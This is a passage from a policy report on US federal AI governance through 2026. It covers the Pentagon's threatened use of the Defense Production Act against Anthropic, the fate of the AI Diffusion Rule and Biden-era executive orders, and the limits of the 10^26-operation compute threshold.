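In February 2026 officials considered using the Act much more forcefully against an AI developer, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company to open its technology to unrestricted military use by that Friday or risk losing its government contract. The Associated Press reported that defense officials also threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or to invoke the Act and use its products without its approval. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had objected to fully autonomous armed drones and AI-assisted mass surveillance. The Pentagon maintained that it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance or for weapons that operate without human involvement.

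The threatened action appeared to fall under Title I, which authorizes priority orders. Such an order would require a developer to supply a customer it might have refused, possibly under conditions it has already rejected, whereas a developer that answers a BIS questionnaire still decides who may use its model and on what terms. The government therefore needs a much stronger legal argument for a priority order than for a demand for information.

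The Pentagon would have needed a stronger argument for some orders than for others. It could have demanded the model Anthropic already supplied, without the contract's ethical restrictions. That would have resembled an ordinary priority order, apart from the dispute over terms. It could instead have told Anthropic to adapt the model and remove its built-in safety limits. That would have been closer to ordering a new product, because a developer may have to retrain a model to change how it responds. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told AP that both would be unprecedented. The government had never used the Act to compel a company to make a product it considered unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service.

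Dodge and others also said that a company can resist an order for something it does not already produce, or one whose terms it considers unreasonable. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI pointed out that the government might try to overrule such a refusal, and thought litigation was realistic if neither side gave way. The day before the deadline, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, threatened to end the partnership and name Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but did not mention the DPA. AP interpreted this as a sign that officials were backing away from using it. It would have been hard to justify both threats, because the Pentagon would have been calling Anthropic's products a risk to the military while using the DPA to obtain them as essential.

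Although the Pentagon's threat is not a legal ruling, it bears on the older dispute about reporting. If the military can order a model under Title I, the model's developer surely belongs to the industrial base that BIS may study under section 705. A future administration could cite the Pentagon's position to justify reviving the reports. The episode also supports the objection about the Act's purpose. Biden had used the Act to ask developers about their safety measures, while Trump's officials considered using it to override those measures. Congress wrote Title I to get products delivered to the military, though nobody had used it for a demand like this one.

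### Expiry and renewal

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done at least 53 times since 1950. Those provisions lapsed at the end of September 2025. A law passed in November set a new expiry date of 30 January 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025), and the annual defence authorisation law then moved the date to 30 September 2026 (updated report, 2026). A stopgap spending bill, which the President signed on 2 September, extended it again to 11 December 2026 (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026).

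During the 2025 lapse, the law firm Haynes Boone advised that agencies could not issue new contracts with priority ratings, but could arguably still place priority orders under rated contracts they had already awarded. The effect of a lapse on section 705 is less clear. The section is not on the Congressional Research Service's list of provisions that do not expire, but its text lets the President demand information for two years after the Act ceases to be in effect. On that wording, a lapse on 11 December 2026 would leave the power in place until December 2028, but only for information needed to administer a law that had lost its main powers. The government could also still pursue violations committed before the lapse.

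A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, would extend the Defense Production Act to 30 September 2031. The House Committee on Financial Services approved the bill 41–0 on 15 April 2026, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a companion bill. In *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, Representative Palmer (2026) proposed only extending the Defense Production Act to the same date, with no provision on AI.

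The House bill would allow priority orders only in response to a national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency that the executive branch has formally declared. Under that rule, the Pentagon would have had to tie an order against Anthropic to such a declaration. The protection is modest because a President can declare a national emergency himself.

The bill's AI provision would create a subcommittee on emerging technology, drawn from the committee of agencies that coordinates use of the Act. The subcommittee would analyse how AI, semiconductors, biotechnology and other fields affect national defence, and how agencies and companies could use them. The provision would not require developers to report training runs.

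Two changes that do not mention AI could matter more if a later President revived the reporting duty. The maximum fine for ignoring a demand under section 705 would rise from $10,000 to $100,000, though that is still trivial for a company that can afford 100,000 H100s. The definition of national defence would also expand to include preparing for public health emergencies, giving BIS a much better reason to ask developers for the results of their biological tests.

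## The reversal of 2025

In its last full week, the Biden administration issued two measures that would have put new conditions on American AI companies. One covered what a company did abroad, and the other what it did on land it leased from the government. Neither applied to a developer that trained models on private land in the United States and kept them there. By the end of July 2025, the Trump administration had stopped enforcing the first measure, revoked the second, and revoked the 2023 order behind the reporting duty.

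### How the AI Diffusion Rule bound American companies

On 13 January 2025 BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It created a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025). The rule divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen close partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, were largely exempt, and China and other countries under a US arms embargo faced a presumption of denial. Every other country had an allocation of chips, usually 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025) explains that BIS would have presumed approval until a country used up its allocation, and would then have refused licences.

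An American cloud company building data centres in Malaysia or Brazil would have competed with local buyers for that allocation. It could avoid this by becoming a "universal validated end user", a status that let it ship chips to its foreign data centres without separate licences and without drawing on the allocation. In return, a company headquartered in the United States had to keep at least half of its computing power at home. It could place no more than a quarter outside the United States and the 18 partner countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that group.

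A company with 400,000 H100s would therefore have had to keep 200,000 in the United States. It could have put up to 100,000 in the middle group of countries, but only 28,000 of those in Malaysia. To run 40,000 there, it would have needed about 571,000 chips in total. The limits pushed companies to build at home but did not govern what they trained on the chips.

Authorised operators also had to report to BIS and meet security conditions covering their networks, buildings, staff and suppliers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) lists secure storage of advanced chips as one of the rule's three main parts, along with the chip controls and a new control on model weights.

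The control on weights was the first of its kind, as Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025) notes. It covered the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, except weights published for anyone to download, because export law does not cover published information. A developer in Texas could have trained a covered model and sold access to it over the internet without a licence, because customers would have received only the model's answers. But it would have needed a licence, or one of the rule's exceptions, to copy the weights to a data centre abroad. A related provision extended the control to some weights produced abroad with American technology.

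Under the rule, an American developer whose model passed the 10^26 threshold would have needed a licence, but only to send the weights abroad. The rule took legal effect on 13 January, but Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) notes that companies did not have to comply until 15 May. By then a new administration was in office.

### Conditions for building on federal land

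President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), on 14 January 2025. The order required the Defense and Energy Departments each to look for at least three sites on federal land where private companies could build "frontier AI data centers". The departments were to choose the companies by the end of June 2025, and the data centres were to reach full capacity by the end of 2027.

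A data centre qualified under the order if it could be used, within a reasonable time, to develop a model that roughly matched or surpassed the state of the art, in performance or in the compute used to train it. Because the order set no fixed threshold, such as 10^26 operations, the definition would not have needed amending as the technology advanced, but a company would have had to guess the current threshold when it applied.

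Applicants had to describe the training they planned and how they would secure the site. The two Secretaries were then to write several further conditions into the leases, as far as the law and national security allowed:

- The company had to follow federal standards for protecting the site and any model weights developed or stored there.
- The owner or operator had to sign an agreement with the government's AI Safety Institute for joint research and evaluations of models developed or run at the site.
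- The company had to report who invested in the data centre and in the models running there, and limit the involvement of anyone the Secretaries objected to on security grounds.
- It had to help with regular assessments of what its models meant for national security, and offer the government access to them on terms no worse than market rates.

The company also had to pay the full cost of the project, including the fair market value of the land, and obtain enough new clean power to match the data centre's use hour by hour.

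The lease terms went further on testing than the draft reporting rule, which would have required developers to report only the results of tests they had chosen to run. Under the lease, government scientists would have studied the models directly. But the order did not require evaluations before release or prohibit releasing a model that did badly on them.

The order's legal basis was also much simpler than the reporting rule's. The government would have acted as a landlord, so it did not need the DPA or a new statute to ask for evaluations. The order's main weakness as a way of supervising developers was that a company that disliked the terms could build elsewhere. It offered land and help with permits in exchange for oversight, and a developer that already had a private site in Texas had little reason to accept.

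### The revocation of the 2023 order

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He did so through section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, according to the notes in *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. Order 14148 cancelled dozens of Biden's orders and memoranda in a single list, with no separate reason for cancelling the AI order.

The revocation immediately ended Biden's instruction to the Secretary of Commerce to require reports. It did not change Section 705 of the DPA or the 2012 order that gave Commerce the President's power under that section. Commerce could still lawfully send AI developers a survey about the defence industry, but the President no longer directed it to do so.

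Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Three White House advisers were to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and the agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. The order also required an action plan within 180 days. It did not name the reporting rule or any other regulation.

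Executive Order 14141 was not on the January list and stayed in force until 23 July 2025, when Trump revoked it through section 4 of Executive Order 14318. The new order aimed to speed up permits for data centres and promised loans, grants, tax incentives and other support for qualifying projects (Federal Register, 2025). The government still wanted data centres and was still willing to offer federal land for them, but the revocation removed Biden's instruction to require model evaluations in the leases.

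### What happened to the draft reporting rule

BIS never finished the quarterly reporting rule it proposed in September 2024. The best place to check whether it has formally abandoned the rule is the Unified Agenda, a list of regulations in preparation that the government publishes twice a year. The Regulatory Information Service Center's *Introduction to the Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2025) explains that agencies sort their entries into five stages. A rule is at the "final rule stage" if the agency's next step is to publish a final rule or take other final action. Withdrawn rules go under "completed actions".

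The spring 2025 edition of the regulatory agenda came out in September 2025, more than seven months after Trump revoked the order behind the rule. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) reproduces BIS's list, which still shows the reporting rule (RIN 0694-AJ55) at the final rule stage. The entry is poor evidence that BIS meant to issue the rule, since the agenda does not bind an agency to its plans and the final rule stage also covers "other final action", which could include dropping a proposal. BIS may have left an old entry in place.

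Later documents do not settle the matter. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities*, in the regulatory plan for fiscal year 2026, names BIS's three most important coming rules, on AI chip exports, copper tariffs and drones. The reporting rule is not among them. It is also not among the seven withdrawn rules listed in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, but that summary of a 2026 agenda covers rules affecting international trade and might well have omitted a domestic survey.

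The rule is dormant. BIS proposed it but has not finalized it, and does not appear to have announced its withdrawal. For developers, a dormant rule has the same practical effect as a withdrawn one, since a proposed rule creates no duties.

It would matter more to a later administration that wanted the reports. BIS could not easily publish the 2024 text as a final rule, because the text describes the reports as a way to carry out the revoked order and uses that order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. BIS would need to justify the reports under the DPA alone, and would be wise to invite comments again. It would also have to deal with Executive Order 14192 of January 2025, which requires agencies to identify at least ten regulations to eliminate for every new one, although that order exempts national-security rules.

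### Altman's second testimony

In 2023 Sam Altman suggested to a group of senators that the government license the development and release of the most capable AI models. On 8 May 2025 he testified before a different group, the Senate Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be for the United States to require prior government approval for AI, as Cruz believed the European Union was doing, and Altman answered that it would be "disastrous".

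He wanted a single, light-touch federal framework. He accepted that some limits on chip exports would be needed, but was glad that the administration meant to drop the Diffusion Rule. Brad Smith of Microsoft, which had published its own licensing plan in 2023, told the same hearing that the rule had made many countries doubt whether they could rely on American suppliers.

Several things had changed in those two years. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that came close to OpenAI's best at a much lower reported cost, so delaying American developers looked riskier. OpenAI and its partners had announced plans to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. The new administration was also openly hostile to the kind of agency Altman had once proposed. His testimony does not show which of these mattered most to him. Some senators had suspected in 2023 that licensing would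 benefit OpenAI, and by 2025 they could reasonably suspect that the company would do better without it.

When Altman changed his mind, supporters of licensing lost their most useful witness, a developer who had asked for it. His reversal was not an argument against licensing, since the risks he described in 2023 had not gone away.

### The Diffusion Rule goes unenforced

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to begin complying, Commerce announced that it would rescind and replace the Diffusion Rule, and told its enforcement officials not to apply it in the meantime. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) found that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in mid-2026, unenforced but not formally rescinded.

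For about eighteen months, therefore, the published regulations required licences that BIS had promised not to ask for. Such a promise is weaker than a repeal because officials can change their minds. Punishing a company for relying on it would have been unfair and probably difficult, but a cautious company planning a data centre that would last ten or fifteen years still had good reason to want the requirements repealed.

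Commerce said the Diffusion Rule would have stifled American innovation with burdensome requirements and damaged relations with the countries in the middle group. Nvidia had attacked it in similar terms in January. The complaint about burden was stronger against this rule than against the reporting rule, because the Diffusion Rule could have stopped an American company from building where it wanted.

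Supporters of the rule answered that without the limits, American companies could put most of their chips wherever power was cheap, and the most valuable clusters might end up in countries with weaker security or close ties to China. Anthropic, an American developer that would have needed licences for its own weights, publicly supported the rule in April 2025 but asked for changes. It wanted middle-group countries with good security to be able to obtain more chips, and fewer chips to be exempt from licensing.

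The two sides also disagreed about whether countries that could not get enough American chips would buy Chinese ones from Huawei, as opponents expected. But in June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. That equals only four of the Diffusion Rule's ordinary country allocations, and Huawei's chips were also lower in quality and in demand within China. Huawei therefore could not have replaced American suppliers in 2025. The opponents' argument is stronger over a longer period, since a country that chooses Chinese chips and software for its first large data centres may keep buying them once Huawei can make more.

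### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, the same day Trump revoked Executive Order 14141. According to CIO Dive, the plan identified more than 90 federal actions on infrastructure, innovation and international policy. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, presented it as a plan for winning a global race.

The plan is a statement of policy, so it places no duties on companies by itself. Miller & Chevalier quote its aim of "exporting its full AI technology stack" to every country willing to join an American alliance. It also calls for stricter enforcement against chip diversion and for closing gaps in the controls on chip-making equipment. At home, it calls for the Commerce Department's testing centre, the renamed AI Safety Institute, to evaluate the most capable models for national-security risks in partnership with their developers. Agencies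 would still learn something about dangerous capabilities, but only from companies that agreed to be tested.

Biden's order had tried to make that exchange compulsory. A developer that wants government contracts, or advice from people with access to classified information about weapons, has good reasons to take part in voluntary tests. But if a developer does not take part, the government has no right to ask what it is training, and might not know that there is a reason to ask.

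### Burden, China and legal authority

When Trump signed Executive Order 14179, the White House said that Biden's order had imposed unnecessarily burdensome requirements that would stifle private innovation and threaten American leadership. That claim is hard to reconcile with the reporting duty, which involved few companies and few hours of work. Even the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had asked BIS only to require reports less often.

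The complaint makes more sense as a fear of later restrictions. A company could accept that a questionnaire is a small burden and still fear that an agency that asks about dangerous capabilities every quarter will eventually want to forbid something. The licensing proposals of 2023 and 2024 gave that fear some basis. But BIS could not have used section 705 to impose prohibitions, and Congress could refuse to pass a licensing law while keeping the reporting requirement.

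Competition with China was the other main reason. Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris in February 2025 that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. That argument has some force against a licence requirement, because developers have to wait for approval and a few months can matter in a close race. It has much less force against a reporting requirement that lets the training run go ahead. Supporters of reporting could also cite competition with China, because a US government that wants to stay ahead has an interest in knowing where the most valuable weights are and whether a Chinese intelligence service could steal them. BIS's plan to receive the reports by ordinary email weakened that argument.

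Some opponents also doubted that the DPA allowed the reports. The Republican majority on a House subcommittee held a hearing on the subject in March 2024, titled "White House Overreach on AI". No court considered the question, because Trump revoked the order before BIS had finished its rule. The administration wanted to end the reports, so it had no reason to resolve the legal objection by asking Congress to authorise them. In February 2026, its officials took a much broader view of the Act when they threatened to use it to obtain Anthropic's models.

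### The replacement rule of March 2026

In May 2025, Commerce promised to replace the Diffusion Rule. The agenda published that September listed a proposal called "Framework for Secure Sharing of Advanced AI Technology with Trusted U.S. Partners Worldwide". BIS had hoped to issue it in August but missed that date by a long way.

On 26 February 2026 BIS sent a final rule on "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House office that reviews important regulations before publication, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). The September agenda had described the project as a more streamlined framework for the secure use of American AI technology abroad. On 13 March the office announced that BIS had withdrawn the draft. The same blog's *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) gives no reason, but its writer expected BIS to submit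 a revised version fairly soon.

The draft that BIS withdrew from review never bound anyone, but the bureau kept the project in its plans. MLex (2026) reported in July that BIS still intended to issue an export-control plan for AI technology that year.

BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that introduced the limit on renting foreign data-centre capacity to Chinese companies. That ended the worldwide licence requirement, the validated-end-user scheme for data centres and the licence for model weights. The BIS (2026) announcement describes the new rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this unusual wording as a sign that the agencies disagreed about issuing the rule, which may also help explain the long delay.

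| Instrument | What it would have meant for American companies | Legal fate |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Commerce had to require reports on large models and clusters | Revoked on 20 January 2025 |
| Draft DPA reporting rule, September 2024 | Quarterly reports and answers to BIS's questions | Never final; dormant, with no announced withdrawal |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Limits on computing power abroad, security conditions, licences to export some weights | Unenforced from 13 May 2025; formally rescinded on 19 November 2026 |
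| Executive Order 14141, January 2025 | Security and evaluation terms for data centres on federal land | Revoked on 23 July 2025 |
| Draft "AI Action Plan Implementation" rule, February 2026 | New terms for exporting AI technology | Withdrawn from White House review in March 2026 |

### What remained for foreign buyers

The licence rules that BIS wrote under Biden in 2022 and 2023 remained in force after all of these changes. Miller & Chevalier report that in May 2026 BIS reminded exporters that dropping the Diffusion Rule had left the earlier regulations in place. According to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), suppliers already needed a licence before the November rule to ship advanced chips to about 40 countries, and to companies anywhere in the world with a Chinese headquarters or parent.

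Trump's officials repeatedly tightened and loosened these controls. They restricted more chips in April 2025 and relaxed the policy on sales to China in January 2026. In July 2026 they moved the United Arab Emirates into a more trusted group, but Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) describes access to advanced chips there as still limited to approved entities. In November they added five countries. Throughout, a foreign buyer's position depended on an American official's decision.

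American companies building abroad did better under the new rules. The Diffusion Rule would have capped their chips in Malaysia at 7 per cent of their total. The November rule has no such cap, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that its exemption for American companies also covers foreign subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is in the United States. The company in the earlier example could now put 40,000 or 100,000 chips in Malaysia without adding any at home. It would still need permission to rent the capacity of more than about 750 of them to Chinese companies.

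Federal duties on domestic developers had ended or never taken effect. The cloud rule remained a proposal, and no federal regulation required developers to report a training run of 10^26 operations or a cluster of 100,000 H100s. California and New York adopted the compute threshold in laws passed in 2025. The federal government did not act on American models again until 2026, when it issued Executive Order 14409 and sent the export-control letter to Anthropic.

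## What the 10^26 threshold catches

California and New York adopted the threshold of 10^26 operations that Biden's officials had chosen for models nobody had yet built. In September 2024, BIS said that virtually every model in use fell below it. In March 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still described the threshold as above the frontier, with the most advanced models at around 10^25. Several models have probably passed it since, but developers rarely publish the compute figures needed to count them.

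### Models and companies above the threshold

Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, has the best public data on training compute. It calculates compute from published details where it can, and otherwise may infer it from the model's benchmark scores. Its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) names xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in Epoch AI's data above 10^26.

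Epoch AI lists 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations, the European Union's threshold. The latest model on the list dates from about the middle of 2025, and only xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 are listed above 10^26. In a September 2026 summary, Epoch AI identifies the training run for xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known.

| Model | Developer | Estimated training compute | Quality of the estimate |
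|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative, probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 |
| Grok-3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10^26 | High precision |
| Grok 4 | xAI | About 5 × 10^26 | Not stated |

Grok-3 would be above the threshold even if its true figure were a third of the estimate. GPT-4.5 could be on either side. Epoch inferred its estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 operations from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and an error of that size could put the true figure at about 1.4 × 10^26. In another article, Epoch uses a rough figure of $200 million for GPT-4.5's main training and $500 million for Grok 4. If the cost per operation was the same, GPT-4.5 used two-fifths as much compute as Grok 4, or about 2 × 10^26 operations.

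On this evidence, xAI has almost certainly crossed the threshold and Anthropic probably has. OpenAI and Google very likely have too, given their hardware, but Epoch's list has no compute figure for OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that five to eight companies fall under the California law, which is plausible. It also places the threshold several orders of magnitude above current training runs, which cannot be right if Epoch's figures are even roughly correct, since GPT-4, released in 2023, used about a fifth of that much compute.

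Compute estimates for the models of 2026 are little more than guesswork. Grok 4, released in July 2025, still tops Epoch's list more than a year later, mainly because developers have stopped disclosing training compute. Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate a run one year after Grok 4 would have used about 2.5 × 10^27 operations. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, estimates about 1.3 × 10^27 for a model it identifies as "probably Mythos 5", from Anthropic. Another, *My picture of the present in AI*, similarly suggests that Mythos was plausibly among the first models large enough to make use of 10^27 operations. Both posts rely on model sizes that Anthropic has not confirmed.

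The best available figure for the total number of models above 10^26 is a May 2025 forecast by Epoch, which projected about 30 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. Epoch counted only notable models that involved a new training run, so DeepSeek's V3 and the R1 model built from it count as one. A regulator that counted every released variant would get a higher number.

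### Better algorithms

A count of operations measures the computation a developer used to train a model. The same number of operations produces a more capable model each year, because researchers find better model designs, data and training methods.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured how fast. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability, and assumed that a model's place on it depends on its training compute in this way:

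ability = k × log(compute) + b.

Here k says how much ability a developer gains from extra compute, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms. To find k they needed models that differed in size but shared a training recipe, and they had enough data for only three families, all from Meta's Llama series. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed ability fell each year by a factor of

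e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

The uncertainty is very large. The central estimate of improvement is fourfold, fivefold or twentyfold a year, depending on which Llama family supplies k, and the range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. When Ho and colleagues looked at the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones, they got ninefold, with a range of threefold to fortyfold. Most other estimates are lower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives twofold to sixfold, while Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites work ranging from threefold to sixtyfold.

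Suppose that in 2023 some ability required exactly 10^26 operations. The ability is hypothetical, because nobody had trained a model that large. The table shows how much compute a developer would need for the same ability in later years. The last row converts the 2026 figures into the number of H100s needed for a 145-day run at 40 per cent of peak speed. A run of 10^26 operations would need 20,000 chips under the same conditions.

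| | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 2024 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2025 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 2026 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| H100s needed in 2026 | About 740 | About 93 |

After three years, the developer needs 1/27 as much compute at the slower rate and 1/216 as much at the faster rate. A university department could obtain 93 H100s. A model trained with 10^26 operations in 2026 would match one that needed 2.7 × 10^27 operations in 2023 at the slower rate, or 2.2 × 10^28 at the faster rate. A law with a fixed threshold therefore leaves increasingly capable models below it.

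The table may overstate what small laboratories can do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with scale: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. If this is right, some of the measured improvement came from developers building at larger scale, and a developer with 93 chips would not get all of it. The table also concerns an ability that another developer has already reached. Companies that reach a new ability first have usually used a great deal of compute, so a fixed threshold is much better at catching them than at catching the developers who copy them two years later.

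### Reasoning models and inference

Until 2024, developers used nearly all their training compute for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training, which shapes the model's behaviour, used about a hundredth as much. Then developers began using reinforcement learning on a much larger scale to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

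According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), these methods let a developer cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. A model that needed 2 × 10^26 operations of pre-training and 2 × 10^24 of post-training could then need only 2 × 10^25 of pre-training and the same post-training. Its total would fall from just over twice the threshold to about a fifth of it. Epoch warns that the tenfold figure is rough and varies between benchmarks.

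OpenAI seems to have made that trade with GPT-5, which outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks but probably took less training compute. According to Epoch, OpenAI was under pressure from competitors and lacked the time, data and spare chips to apply the new methods to a model of GPT-4.5's size. If Epoch's lower estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute is right, GPT-5 was the strongest model of August 2025 but fell below the threshold meant to identify such models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations of pre-training if it had followed the pattern of earlier GPT releases.

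The gap may not last, because developers were scaling up post-training so fast that Epoch expected it to become a large part of total training compute within about a year. Epoch also predicted that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5. California's law would count the growth in post-training, since its total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

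Neither California's count nor the 2023 order's includes inference, the compute used to run a finished model. A user can let a reasoning model think for longer, or have it try a problem many times and keep the best answer. Ord, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), argues that a model below the threshold could in this way become as powerful as models above it, which he thinks threatens the whole approach. Performance levels off, however, and a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times its usual inference compute might be unable to use most of it. Adding inference to the threshold would also change what the law regulates, because the same model would be covered for one customer and exempt for another. Barnett notes that inference on a dangerous scale may require large clusters that regulators could already be watching.

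### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Suppose the larger model has a trillion parameters and took slightly more than 10^26 operations to train. Using it to generate 10 trillion tokens of training text, at two operations per parameter for each token, takes 2 × 10^25 operations. Training a 200-billion-parameter model on that text takes 6 × 200 billion × 10 trillion, or 1.2 × 10^25, operations.

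The student model is at about an eighth of the threshold if the law counts only its own training, and about a third if it also counts the compute used to generate the training text. It crosses the threshold only if the larger model's training is counted too. Epoch raises the question of which compute to count but doesn't answer it. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their efficiency calculation because the compute behind them is hard to attribute.

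The problem is smaller when one company makes both models, since the larger one already brings that company to the regulator's attention. It is more serious when a different developer trains the student model, using a competitor's answers collected over the internet or an open model it has downloaded, because that developer may never come near 10^26. Simple fine-tuning of an open model takes even less compute, typically under 1 per cent of the amount used in pre-training according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so counting it will seldom change whether the law applies.

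### Clusters above 10^20 operations per second

The cluster threshold, equal to about 100,000 H100s, has become outdated faster than the model threshold. In November 2026 Epoch AI (2026) put the largest known AI data centre at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, fifteen times the threshold. There appears to be no published count of sites above the threshold, but at least three American ones clearly qualify. Amazon's New Carlisle site, built for Anthropic, is equivalent to roughly 700,000 H100s. *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a collection of Epoch's posts, records that Meta's Prometheus followed New Carlisle as the largest single site, and that Epoch expects no site to be meaningfully larger than xAI's Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027. Colossus 1, an earlier record holder, is very probably above the threshold as well.

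These figures are for data centres, but the 2023 order defined a cluster as machines joined by fast links. A site with several separate networks could contain several clusters, or none large enough to report. The total is growing quickly because the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter rises 2.5-fold a year.

The number of reportable sites is also a poor measure of how much hardware a company controls. A company with 1.5 million H100s has one site above the reporting threshold if it keeps them all in one place, ten if it splits them into sites of 150,000 chips, and none if it splits them into sixteen sites of 93,750.

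OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters, and Google did the same with Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the necessary compute "was not available as part of one cluster". OpenAI split the work for an engineering reason, but a company could also do so to avoid a report. A regulator could have ignored that possibility when only hobbyists and academics trained models across distant machines, but major developers now split their training too.

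A training run split across clusters still counts in full toward a threshold for total operations, but *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) warns that it may be difficult to detect if nobody links the clusters' records. Barnett, who wants governments to be able to halt AI development, suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size at which monitoring begins, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic that distributed training produces. All three would be far more intrusive than a duty to report the largest data centres.

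### The case for compute as a filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler defend the threshold as an initial filter. They argue that training compute identifies the models that deserve a closer look, and that any stricter requirements should be based on evaluations of what those models can do.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker reached a much less favourable conclusion in the same year. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, she called the link between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and thought that a threshold fixed in advance would probably not reduce the risk. A threshold does little harm when it subjects a harmless model to testing, but it is no use against a dangerous model that falls below it, and GPT-5 suggests that this can happen even with a leading company's flagship. Hooker's argument is the more convincing one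 about a threshold fixed in statute, but it is weaker against one that an agency reviews every year.

It is not clear whether the agency should raise or lower the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 81 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with a 5% chance of more than 148. Epoch projects a median of more than 200 by 2030, with scenarios ranging from about 60 to 500. An office that expected to question at most 15 companies in 2024 might want a higher threshold to keep its workload manageable, although the number of companies should grow more slowly than the number of models because many of the models will come from the same few developers. Improving algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, as MIRI told BIS in 2024.

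The rules could cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. In Epoch's median scenario, only 11 new models would qualify in 2030. The agency's workload would stay nearly constant, but a model could drop out of the rules without becoming any safer, just because a competitor had trained a larger one. The agency would also need to know the size of the largest run, and it would not know that in 2026.

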